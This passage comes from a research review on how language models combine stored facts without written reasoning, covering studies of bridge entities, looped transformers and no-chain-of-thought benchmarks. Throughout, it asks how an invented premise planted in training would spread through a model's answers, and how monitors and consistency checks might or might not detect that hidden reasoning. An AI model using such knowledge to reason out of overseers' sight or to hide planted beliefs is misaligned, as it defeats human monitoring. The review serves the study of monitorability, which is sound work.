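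The success with exposed people is harder to interpret. One of the sentences that leave out the name, "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford," already answers the question of where Marcus Halloway's friend was born. The model was not finetuned on that question, but it may simply have memorized the answer during pretraining.

Some of the results suggest that the model recalls the answer from memory instead of combining facts. Sentences that included the friend's name did not help, although they contain all the information needed to combine the facts. They are of little use for recall because they do not put "Ashford" directly after "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in". Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1–2% even for exposed people, and the pretraining text contained no three-step facts.

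The clearest sign that the model was not combining facts is its accuracy on two-step questions where it knew both facts. A model that combines facts should do better on these questions, but with all four kinds of text, it answered 60% of them correctly, compared with 76% of two-step questions overall. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the extra text created associations for particular people instead of a general ability to combine facts.

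The paper concludes that a model needs exposure to composed text to combine facts without written reasoning. Its experiments support this for small models, but the half-real experiment contradicts it as a general rule. Llama could sometimes name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language, Scala, even though she never appeared in a composed example. This may be because Scala had appeared in many.

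### First step or second step

Three studies of small transformers trained from scratch make this explanation more precise. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 made-up facts and 273,600 two-step questions. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-step questions, so the model learned these only as single facts.

The model did learn to combine facts, eventually reaching perfect accuracy on new questions that joined two facts from the other 95%. Later in training, it also made progress on questions where an excluded fact was the first step. When an excluded fact was the second step, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

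*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports a more targeted test, in which selected facts never appeared as the second step in a training question. The model could not use these facts as second steps, even though it had seen them in other roles. The more often a fact had appeared as a second step, the earlier in training the model learned to answer new questions that used it that way.

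This would explain the half-real experiment, in which the first step was the invented fact about Nadia and the second was the real fact about Scala. The original training text probably included many passages that mentioned Scala's creator without naming Scala just before. In the experiment with invented couples, by contrast, the model had never used Hay's birth city as a second step.

The third study had a different result for first steps. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained models with up to 15 million parameters on fictional profiles. The models could use a fact as a first or second step only if it had appeared in that position in a two-step training question. The amount of information the models stored also suggested that they had to learn each fact twice, once for each position. When they wrote out their reasoning,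 one copy was enough. The half-real result favours Zhang's more permissive finding for large pretrained models, but no experiment has settled the question.

If position matters in large models too, it would affect which answers the dam premise could change. To answer "how likely is the dam to fail?", the network first has to retrieve the certificate and then the effect of certification. The second step is common knowledge that the network has used many times, so the premise has some chance of changing the answer. To answer "how likely is the largest dam in the district to fail?", the network has to identify the dam before it can retrieve the certificate, and training has given it no practice in using the certificate as a later step.

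The two questions are about the same dam, so honest answers would agree. A checker could therefore ask about each dam twice, once by name and once by description, and look for differences without needing to know the premise. This would produce false alarms, though, because a model that doesn't know which dam is the largest will also give different answers.

### Where composed examples could come from

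Text about real facts contains many examples that combine them, because people often refer to things indirectly and mention consequences without giving every step. An invented premise has no such examples. For example, nobody writes about how a certificate that never existed lowered an insurance premium. Even if a network acquired the premise, it would by default have it only as an isolated fact.

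The most direct way to supply the missing examples is to train on text that assumes the premise and describes its effects, such as a news story about the newly certified dam and its cheaper insurance. Someone would have to write or generate this text, and it would remain in the training data, where others could find it. Rewarding the network for answers that fit the premise would also work, but if training has to reward each answer separately, the premise no longer saves any effort.

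Training on related documents in a shared context might be an easier way to help a model combine their facts. Developers usually fill each training sequence with several documents to avoid wasting space, so a document that states the premise could end up next to one that explains what certification means. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this packing in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. They trained three open models on Wikipedia articles, either singly or in packs of two to ten, then tested them on questions that require information from several articles. Each pack combined articles linked to the same question, including some irrelevant ones.

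Packing articles together raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 58.6% to 64.6% on one set of questions, with four articles per pack, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 62.3% to 79.2% on another, with six. The benefit largely disappeared when the model could not attend from one article to another. It also depended on changing the packs in every round of training. When trained on fixed pairs of articles, Gemma scored 57.0%, slightly worse than without packing.

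These gains do not show that packing helps a model combine facts silently, because the models write out the articles they remember before answering, which is a form of written reasoning. Prato and colleagues use "latent" to mean that the model has no access to the articles during the test. Much of the improvement came from better recall. For Llama 3.2 3B on the second set, the share of correctly chosen articles that contained invented content fell from 21.8% to 4.6%. The experiment with couples in the same document is more relevant evidence on silent answers, but there the model may only have linked the first name to the city.

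Some training data might help without stating any consequences. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* describes adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself, much like the empty statements that Ma, Huang and colleagues used against the reversal curse. In synthetic experiments, this was enough for a transformer to combine facts it had never seen combined. If this also worked in large models, training on a premise would not require a composed example for every consequence. The bridge entities would only have to be familiar to the model in the right way, as a real dam or inspectorate might already be.

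Longer chains of inference are harder to learn. To conclude from the certificate that the inspector claimed travel costs, a network has to infer the visit from the certificate, then the claim from the visit. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three and four steps. The models learned to answer all of them in a single forward pass, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Starting with easier questions reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem. If no training examples combine a premise with other facts, the premise would therefore be less likely to affect answers that are more steps away, including those a checker might use to test the story.

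## Where the chain breaks inside the network

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups in a single forward pass, and Lennon, the bridge entity, is represented only in the hidden states.

A model that has learned both facts could still fail to combine them for several reasons. It might identify Lennon so late that few useful layers remain. The remaining layers might not store the fact about his wife. Or they might store it but be unable to use the earlier layers' representation of him. More layers would help with late identification, while a missing fact calls for different training, and an incompatible representation might need only a small change to the architecture.

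### Too late for the second lookup

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge entity in six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They generated 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of 'Imagine' is", which leaves out the singer, the full question didn't test whether the model performed two lookups. They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite being able to answer both single steps.

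To read a hidden state, the researchers copied it into a different prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the state represents. If the state at the word "Imagine" produced a description of John Lennon, they counted Lennon as present. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 when the model answered correctly and around layer 12 when it did not.

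The team then gave the model more layers to process the late bridge entity, using a method they call back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and continued the pass from there, so the state went through some layers twice. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. The figures therefore measure how many failures extra processing could repair if someone knew in advance where to apply it.

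However, the late appearance of the bridge entity does not by itself explain the failures. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed questions than in the successful ones. In Llama 3 70B's failures, it appeared around layer 29 of 80, which left about 50 layers for the second lookup. If the bridge entity did appear too late, the layers that held the next fact had already run.

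### Putting the facts in order

Suppose a model stores the fact about Lennon's wife in layer 10 and the fact about the song in layer 20. By the time it identifies Lennon, the pass is already beyond layer 10, so it can't look up his wife there. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck. A model should then answer about half of the two-step questions correctly. Models did no better than chance on questions about their invented couples, so the wrong order cannot be the whole problem.

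They also tested whether the order of the facts across layers mattered, by controlling which layers of Llama 3 8B could change during training. They trained layers 0 to 12 on the marriages with the other layers frozen, then layers 12 to 24 on the birth cities, and finally all the layers on two-step questions about other couples. They ran through this sequence twice to limit forgetting. This should have put the facts in the order the questions required, but accuracy without written reasoning did not improve. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

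The team also tried to make the bridge entity appear by adding a penalty during training on two-step questions. The penalty applied if the hidden state in layer 10, at the end of the phrase describing the spouse, did not point to the spouse's name. In one version, the state had to predict the name as an output. In the other, it had to resemble the name's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the network. Neither version helped. The models learned to produce the right names for the couples in the training questions, but not for those in the test. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a bridge entity in a usable form would have been enough.

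### An output that cannot serve as an input

When a network learns that Russ is married to Hay, training makes it better at producing "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input. Neither task requires the network to represent "Hay" the same way in both roles. A model that reasons in writing converts the output into an input by writing the word and then reading it back. Nothing guarantees that this conversion happens within a single forward pass.

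Balesni and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues have since found such a mismatch in the eight-layer model that could use an unpractised fact as a first step but never as a second. When that model answers a two-step question, it has identified the bridge entity by layer 5 and looks up the second fact in layers 6 to 8.

The layers divide the work differently when the model recalls a single fact. Given "Hay" and "birth city", the lower layers find "Showing", and the upper layers only turn it into an output. However often the model trains on this fact, its upper layers are never trained to find Showing from Hay.

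Measurements of the upper layers support this account. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, so the layers in between did little more than convert that state into another form. For two-step questions, the fit was clearly worse. The team also blocked attention in layers 6 to 8, so that information about the required entity could no longer reach the last position. This hardly affected single facts, but accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

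If the diagnosis is right, training the upper layers on the unpractised facts should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues did this by presenting the facts in the form those layers would receive them, as pairs of hidden states taken from inside the network. The training included none of the two-step answers, yet accuracy on the questions that had failed rose substantially. In a related test, they fed the embeddings of all the facts directly into the upper half of the network during training. The model then answered nearly every question that combined a practised first step with an unpractised second one. But this training interfered with what the upper layers already did, and accuracy on questions with unpractised first steps fell from over 80% to about 6%.

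These results may also explain why putting the facts in order did not help Llama. Its layers 12 to 24 learned the birth cities from questions that contained the word "Hay", so they learned to find the city from a name in the input. They may be unable to retrieve the city when the name isn't written, even though the fact is in the right place.

### Teaching the network that Hay is Hay

The simplest way to close the gap between Hay as an output and Hay as an input is to teach the network that they are the same. To do this, Lin, Chen and Xu's *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* uses training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. The team trained models from scratch on first steps, second steps and these examples, without any two-step questions.

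In the easiest setting, where each starting entity leads to only one bridge entity, models built like GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma all answered nearly every two-step question correctly. When the team kept the repetitions for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely matched the share kept.

This success does not show that the models took two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer network in which the score of each possible answer y is a simple sum over the parts of the question:

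score(y) = W[a,y] + W[r₁,y] + W[r₂,y]

Here a is the starting entity, b is the bridge entity, c is the correct answer, r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, and W is a table that training fills in. The relations favour a type of answer, such as cities, and the row for a must determine which one is right. The second-step facts raise the entry for c in row b, and the repetitions raise the entry for b in the same row. The first-step facts raise the entry for b in row a. As with the similar remedy for the reversal curse, training favours the simplest table that fits. In that table row a resembles row b, so the entry for c in row a rises too.

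Lin and colleagues prove that c then receives the highest score on the two-step question, but not if the repetitions are missing. The network has gained a direct link from a to c. It never looks anything up from b, and a sum of this kind cannot perform a second lookup.

A direct link does not record which relation it came from. If Russ has a spouse, a friend and a boss who were born in different cities, Russ is linked to all three cities, but nothing in the links identifies the spouse's birthplace. As expected, accuracy fell for every type of model as the number of first relations rose from one to nine. The decline in the standard GPT-2 model followed a similar pattern to that in the one-layer network, which suggests that it relied on a similar shortcut.

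Lin and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by starting training from smaller weights or penalising large weights more heavily. The hidden state for "Russ's spouse" then moved closer to the state for "Hay", as expected if the network identifies Hay and uses the result. Training can apparently produce a network that does this or one that does not, and a high score on two-step questions does not show which.

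Large pretrained models can already repeat a name on request, so they may have this ingredient from the start. The team finetuned several of them on single facts and then tested them on prompts that left out the middle relation. For a question about the birthplace of a novel's author, the prompt was "the novel was born in the city of". If the model had learned to answer the full question, this meaningless prompt also made it more likely to name the right city.

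A premise might spread along such links too. Training that ties the dam to a certificate could also tie it directly to a low risk of failure, even if the network never uses the certificate as a step in its reasoning. But the dam also has an owner, an insurer and a maintenance record, each with its own consequences, and the shortcut becomes less reliable as the number of such relations grows.

### When the answer comes before the bridge

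All these explanations assume that a network finds the bridge entity before the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption using the same decoding method as Biran and colleagues. Among questions for which they could read both the first bridge entity and the final answer from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37% of those with two steps, 46% of those with three and 70% of those with four. They call this layer-order inversion.

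On average, two-step questions still followed the expected order, with the bridge entity appearing near layer 5 and the answer near layer 10, so the result does not overturn the earlier finding about them. But it makes it unlikely that the network handles longer chains as a strict sequence of lookups. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, at different words of the question, and that attention in later layers selects among them. If a question asks for the capital of some country, certain capitals may become likely answers before the network has identified the country.

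This account offers another explanation for why back-patching works. Sending a late hidden state back through the early layers may strengthen the recall of the answer, which would help even if no second lookup needed more time. The account also fits a finding by Biran and colleagues. In 40% of the questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong, they could read the correct answer from the hidden states at the end of the question. In those cases, the model had come close to the answer but had not selected it.

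Researchers may decode an answer that the model doesn't use. Early states produce noisy descriptions, and a common city or country may match the answer by accident. Liu and colleagues filtered out the least relevant descriptions and still found inversions in longer questions. They also disrupted individual states to see which affected the model's answer. In GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, the early states at the last words of the question mattered more than those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered far more, so the stronger model seems to have depended less on early recall.

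An invented premise would gain little from this kind of recall, because it relies on associations that the network has already formed.

### What a second copy costs

If the upper layers need their own access to a fact, training has to store the fact in those layers. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) measured how long that takes in an eight-layer model, using 40,000 made-up facts and a large set of two-step questions. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but until then it had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-step questions correctly. Its accuracy on new questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many training steps. Researchers use the term "grokking" for improvement that comes long after a model has fitted its training data.

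Wang and colleagues traced the change inside the network. At first, the model mostly memorised the answer to each training question. Later, it came to rely on a more compact method, in which the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers use a second copy of the facts to find the answer. This method stores each fact at most twice, whereas the number of memorised answers grows with the number of questions. Training ordinarily favours smaller weights, so the model gradually shifts to the more compact method.

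The ratio of two-step questions to single facts determined how quickly this happened, while the total amount of data made no difference. With 18 two-step questions for each fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the process somewhat differently. On questions similar to the training data, it finds that models that reuse their layers follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking. Long training would then mainly connect memorised facts to an existing path.

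After two million training steps, the model's accuracy was still zero on questions that combined facts it had only seen on their own. The upper layers had copied only the facts that served as the second reasoning step during training, and nothing in the training data rewarded copying the rest.

The same kind of model did learn to compare entities, even when their facts had never appeared in a comparison. Comparing two ages requires two lookups, but neither depends on the other's result, so both can happen in the same layers. A model may therefore apply a premise more easily to some kinds of question than to others. For example, asking whether this dam's latest certificate is newer than its neighbour's requires comparing two stored facts, while asking how the insurer responded to the certificate requires a chain of lookups in which the second depends on the first.

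Storage is a separate cost. Johnston and colleagues worked out how many bits a network needs to answer two-step questions about N people linked by R relations. Leaving aside the names themselves, the main terms are:

| How the network stores the answers | Bits required |
|---|---|
| One set of facts, used for both steps | N × R × log₂ N |
| Two sets, one for each step | 2 × N × R × log₂ N |
| Every two-step answer separately | N × R² × log₂ N |

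With the 17 relations in their data, separate answers take 17 times as much space as a single set of facts.

Their finding of two copies for silent answers makes it plausible that silent two-step reasoning needs about twice the storage, but the measurement is rough. It relies on an earlier estimate that a fully trained transformer stores about 2 bits per parameter, and the models in the main experiment stored only about 1.6 on single facts, so the baseline is uncertain. The team also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the bridge entity from the hidden states. The probes worked no better in models that seemed to combine facts than in models that seemed to have memorised the answers. Wang and colleagues arrived at the same factor of two by a different route, but as an upper limit, because their model copied only some of the facts.

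A second copy of a single premise would take up negligible extra storage. The difficulty is getting training to create that copy, because training does not always lead to the solution that needs less storage. In one version of their experiment, Johnston and colleagues gave each person fewer relations, which made individual two-step answers count for more during training. The models then memorised these answers one at a time and barely learned the single facts. They had enough capacity to do much better by combining facts, but they would first have had to lose answers they had already memorised.

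Ordinary text may provide too little practice even for easier problems. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to eight billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of filtered and rewritten web text. In one test, the prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question that required combining two of these statements. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

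These models had no further training after pretraining. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples to the training data from an early stage, which developers have good commercial reasons to do. This would also further train later layers to use the results of earlier ones, including results that depend on a false premise.

### Running the same layers twice

A network that runs its hidden states through the same layers twice does not need a second copy of each fact, because anything the layers can look up on the first pass is also available on the second. Zhang and colleagues built such a looped network by giving the top four layers of their model the same weights as the bottom four.

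Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when the second step was an unpractised fact. It reached 84% when both steps were unpractised, although another part of the paper gives this figure as about 60%. The gains were smaller but still large for a Llama-style network trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata, which scored 74% and 62% on the two kinds of question.

Sharing weights also made the model's hidden states for the same entity more similar across layers. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 with the state of the same entity at layer 1, when it entered as an input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two states that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

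Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DiscoLoop*. They divided 1,000 made-up entities into two groups with no facts linking them. The networks learned single facts about both groups but saw two-step questions about only one. In Zhang's data, by contrast, an entity with an unpractised fact could still appear as a bridge in other training questions. The table shows the percentage of new two-step questions each network answered correctly.

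| Network | Group with two-step training | Group with single facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with twice as many separate layers | below 20 | about 0 |
| Looped | 71.1 | 8.3 |
| Looped, with the bridge entity's form corrected | near 100 | near 100 |
| DiscoLoop | near 100 | near 100 |

The plain looped network solved the problems of timing and storage. After the first loop, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups, and the second loop could use every fact the first could. But the hidden state that carried the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's embedding, which was the form the layers had learned to take as input.

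Fu and colleagues corrected this form without any further training. Between the loops, they replaced the hidden state h with a mixture of h and the embedding e of the most likely entity:

h ← (1 − α)h + αe

Accuracy on the single-facts-only group rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and approached 100% with α at about 0.5. The weights, the facts and the number of layers stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence that a mismatch of form can prevent a network from combining facts it has stored.

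DiscoLoop builds the correction into the network. After each loop except the last, it calculates the probability that each word comes next, averages the words' embeddings weighted by these probabilities, and adds the result to the hidden state. When Fu and colleagues wrote the same facts as English sentences, DiscoLoop still correctly answered about 95% of questions about the group with single facts only. It also correctly answered a substantial share of three-step questions about such a group, on which the other two networks failed completely.

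They then pretrained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain looped model. This shows the design is compatible with normal language modelling, but the benchmarks do not measure whether a model can combine facts it learned separately. They have not yet tested larger models or tried adding loops to existing ones.

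If the results carry over to large models, a certificate that a network had learned only as an isolated fact could affect its answers about failure rates and insurance, even if no training example combined these facts. A premise would then spread much more easily. DiscoLoop might also make the premise easier to detect, because part of what it passes between loops is a weighted mixture of known words. A monitor could read the most likely words at that point and might find "certified" among them, even if the word never appeared in the question or the answer.

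## How well current models combine facts they already know

Most of the networks that failed to combine facts were small or had only just learned those facts. The largest language models have learned many facts that their training text repeated thousands of times, and since 2024 they have become much better at combining these without writing out their reasoning. The size of the improvement is hard to measure, because a model can correctly answer a question built from separate facts without combining them.

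### Combining facts or remembering the answer

A model could name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born by recalling that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games. It could also answer correctly without recalling either fact. Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and the United States is a reasonable guess for any question about a host country.

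In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out both shortcuts with a set of 7,232 two-step questions called SOCRATES. To exclude remembered answers, they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. The training text of models such as GPT-4o is private, so they also checked for such pairs with Google Search. Models still scored high after this stricter check on the types of question they had done well on.

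To exclude guesses, they gave each model the same question with the key information missing, for example with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If the model got both versions right, that question did not count for that model. They also threw out replies that wrote down the intermediate step or listed several candidates. The score, which they call latent composability, is then

two-step questions answered correctly / two-step questions for which the model knows both single facts

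When Yang's team built a comparable set of questions without these precautions, scores were about three times as high. In an earlier set of 8,693 questions about celebrities, 85% had a starting person and an answer that appeared together in a single public collection.

The table shows the percentages for the two best of the 41 models they tested, without written reasoning.

| Bridge entity | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
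|---|---|---|
| Country | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Year | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| All types | 7.6 | 8.4 |

The overall scores are low mainly because about 96% of the questions use a year as the bridge entity. Only 166 use a country, so the high scores on those questions come from a small sample, but a gap of more than 75 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its overall score rose to 92.8%.

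Yang and colleagues suspect that training text presents facts about countries together, or already combined, more often than facts about years. Writers often refer to a country indirectly and then mention its capital or anthem, but they rarely refer to 1984 as the year Scarlett Johansson was born and then say who hosted the Olympics. This explanation would fit the experiments in which small transformers could use a fact as a second step only after they had been trained on it in that position.

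Larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points on the questions that allowed a fair comparison, and the team concluded that adding parameters alone would not improve silent reasoning much. They also found a few correct answers that memorization cannot explain. These came from OLMo 7B, a small open model whose training text is public, so the team could confirm that the starting entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. At some point in its training, the model correctly answered 13 of the 110 two-step questions for which it had got both single facts right.

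### Questions joined by a number

A set of questions from January 2026 guards against remembered answers in a different way, by using a number to join two unrelated facts. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Writers have no reason to mention Nikola Tesla's death and that element together. Other questions use the number to pick a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year. Some questions add a third step, such as finding the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

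A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. The set also leaves out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. The model has to reply with the answer alone, and a reply with any text before the answer counts as an error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
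|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

The filler is a list of the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contains no information and adds no layers to the network. But the network processes every token in its input, so the extra tokens give it more positions at which to look up facts and compute results that later positions can use. Background text in a long prompt might help in the same way, so the scores with filler may be closer to what a model can do in ordinary use.

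GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7% on two steps and 3.9% on three, so models have clearly improved on the same test. The improvement hasn't been steady, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the earlier Opus 4. Every model was at or near chance on four steps.

Lack of knowledge does not explain the errors, because Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly, and 96.8% of the composed ones when it could write out its reasoning. The models in the experiment with invented couples also did better when they could write out their reasoning.

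The scores for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. The test supplied the start of the model's reply and marked as wrong any reply that included reasoning. The model may still have written hidden reasoning in some cases, which would make its scores too high. Its failure on four-step questions suggests that this didn't happen often, since written reasoning would have made them easy.

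Models do much better when neither lookup depends on the other. Asked for the sum of two stored numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When a harder version asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini, although both models recall the elements well. The small transformers that could compare two entities but not chain two facts had the same difficulty, so it seems to persist at a much larger scale.

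Even adding two known numbers was once a test of whether models would ever combine facts without writing out any steps. A forecasting question from January 2023 was whether a language model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death in this way by 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both did so in all 128 attempts.

### What GPT-6 Astra gets right and wrong

Tests from September 2026 show another large improvement. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written questions, with at least 20 attempts at each. The prompt told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for either model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

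One group of questions shows the limit of Astra's ability to combine facts. In each, Astra must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the versions of the question differ in how directly they identify that city.

| How the question identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
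|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the last drop in accuracy probably comes from the length of the chain. The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, since each figure comes from 50 attempts. Repeating one question also measures only how reliably a model answers that question. With other facts, Astra's accuracy might start to fall after fewer or more steps.

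Astra also failed all 20 attempts at a cipher task, as did Sol. The task gave one coded phrase with its solution and required the model to decode another. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks, again without written reasoning. Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 31% of sudokus, 24% of crosswords and 15% of KenKen puzzles, in which the numbers in a grid must satisfy arithmetic rules. These puzzles require many choices that depend on one another, which a solver would normally record by filling in the grid on paper.

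The same work estimates Astra's time horizon, which is how long a person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Because Astra made almost no mistakes on ten of the sets, the testers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without the imaginary sets, the estimate for tasks with short answers rises from about 19 minutes to 150.

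A model with a long time horizon may still be unable to follow a long chain of stored facts. A person who knew all the facts could probably answer the question about Einstein's birthplace in under two minutes, but Astra usually gets it wrong. Chained recall therefore seems harder for Astra than human solution times would suggest. A model needs this kind of recall to work out the more distant consequences of a premise it never states.

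Models increasingly reason without leaving a written trace. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help with overseeing AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it solved only problems that would take such a student six minutes at most. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that silent reasoning improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity,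 which means better text prediction after initial training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Since better text prediction is a basic goal of training, developers may be improving silent reasoning without trying to.

Architecture may explain part of Astra's lead. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Looping let small networks use one stored copy of a fact at any step of a chain. It could therefore help a great deal with chained recall even if the depth of OpenAI's models has at most doubled since GPT-4, as the company's chief scientist has indicated. But Sol and Astra also differ in other ways, and no published test has isolated the effect of looping in a model of this size.

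### When the question supplies the facts

A model that fails a two-step question may be unable to retrieve the facts in a usable form, or unable to follow the chain. Putting the facts in the prompt helps show which problem it is. For questions whose steps were linked by a number, one version of the prompt included a table for each step, such as a list of years with the winner of the physics prize in each. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of the four-step questions. Without the tables, it had scored lower on two-step questions than Opus 4, which got 31%.

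The tables make each step easy, because the model only has to find a matching string and read the entry beside it. But the result shows that the model can follow a chain of three steps in a single forward pass. Its difficulty with stored facts is mostly in retrieving them at the right point and in a form the next step can use.

Astra has followed much longer chains of facts when the data is supplied. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports no errors in 1,000 lookup questions with chains of up to ten steps. When Astra answered the airport questions from memory, its accuracy had dropped to 70% at four steps.

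These results seem hard to reconcile with Allen-Zhu's. In that work, models with eight billion parameters barely beat guessing on a two-step question when all the facts were in the prompt. The whole problem was seven short sentences about people born in the same year. Every model scored at least 99.1% on a one-step version that stated the answer directly. The models could find a birth year in the prompt but could not reliably follow "born in the same year as" to reach it.

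Allen-Zhu also tried different wordings, other attributes such as cities and colleges, and networks that combined attention with other ways of carrying information forward. Two-step answers remained unreliable in all of these tests. The models were otherwise competitive for their size, so good scores on standard benchmarks do not show that a model can reason through even two steps.

Astra is presumably much larger than these models, but training probably matters more than size. In related experiments by Allen-Zhu, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow chains through supplied data almost perfectly, because their training included many examples of such chains. A network with eight billion parameters therefore has ample capacity for two steps, but it lacks practice even after training on a trillion tokens of web text. Commercial models are trained on far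 more text and then trained further on problems that require reasoning, whereas Allen-Zhu tested the networks before any such further training.

Llama 3 8B, another model of the same size, supports this explanation. It did better than chance when Balesni and colleagues put the facts about eleven invented couples in its prompt, and its developers had trained it on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu used. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the skill appears gradually with training. On that view, Allen-Zhu's result shows an early stage, and the results for Opus 4.5 and Astra show a much later one.

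Success with supplied facts does not directly show that a model could reason from an unstated premise, because that premise is never in the input. But a question can supply everything else. If a question about the dam includes the rules for inspections, the insurer's price list and the inspectorate's travel policy, a model has to recall only that the inspector certified the dam, and can find the remaining steps in the text. If it handles such chains of stored and supplied facts as well as Astra handles supplied data, it would work out many more of the premise's consequences from a detailed question than from a short one. None of these tests includes such mixed chains, although a predictor that reads long documents before answering would meet them all the time.

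### Familiar facts and new ones

The facts in these tests are among the most familiar to a model. Atomic numbers, Nobel laureates and Einstein's birthplace appear in many documents, in different wordings and in both directions. Many of these facts also appear as intermediate steps. A newly invented fact has not appeared in any of these ways, so a high score on familiar facts does not show how well a model would combine a false premise with the rest of its knowledge.

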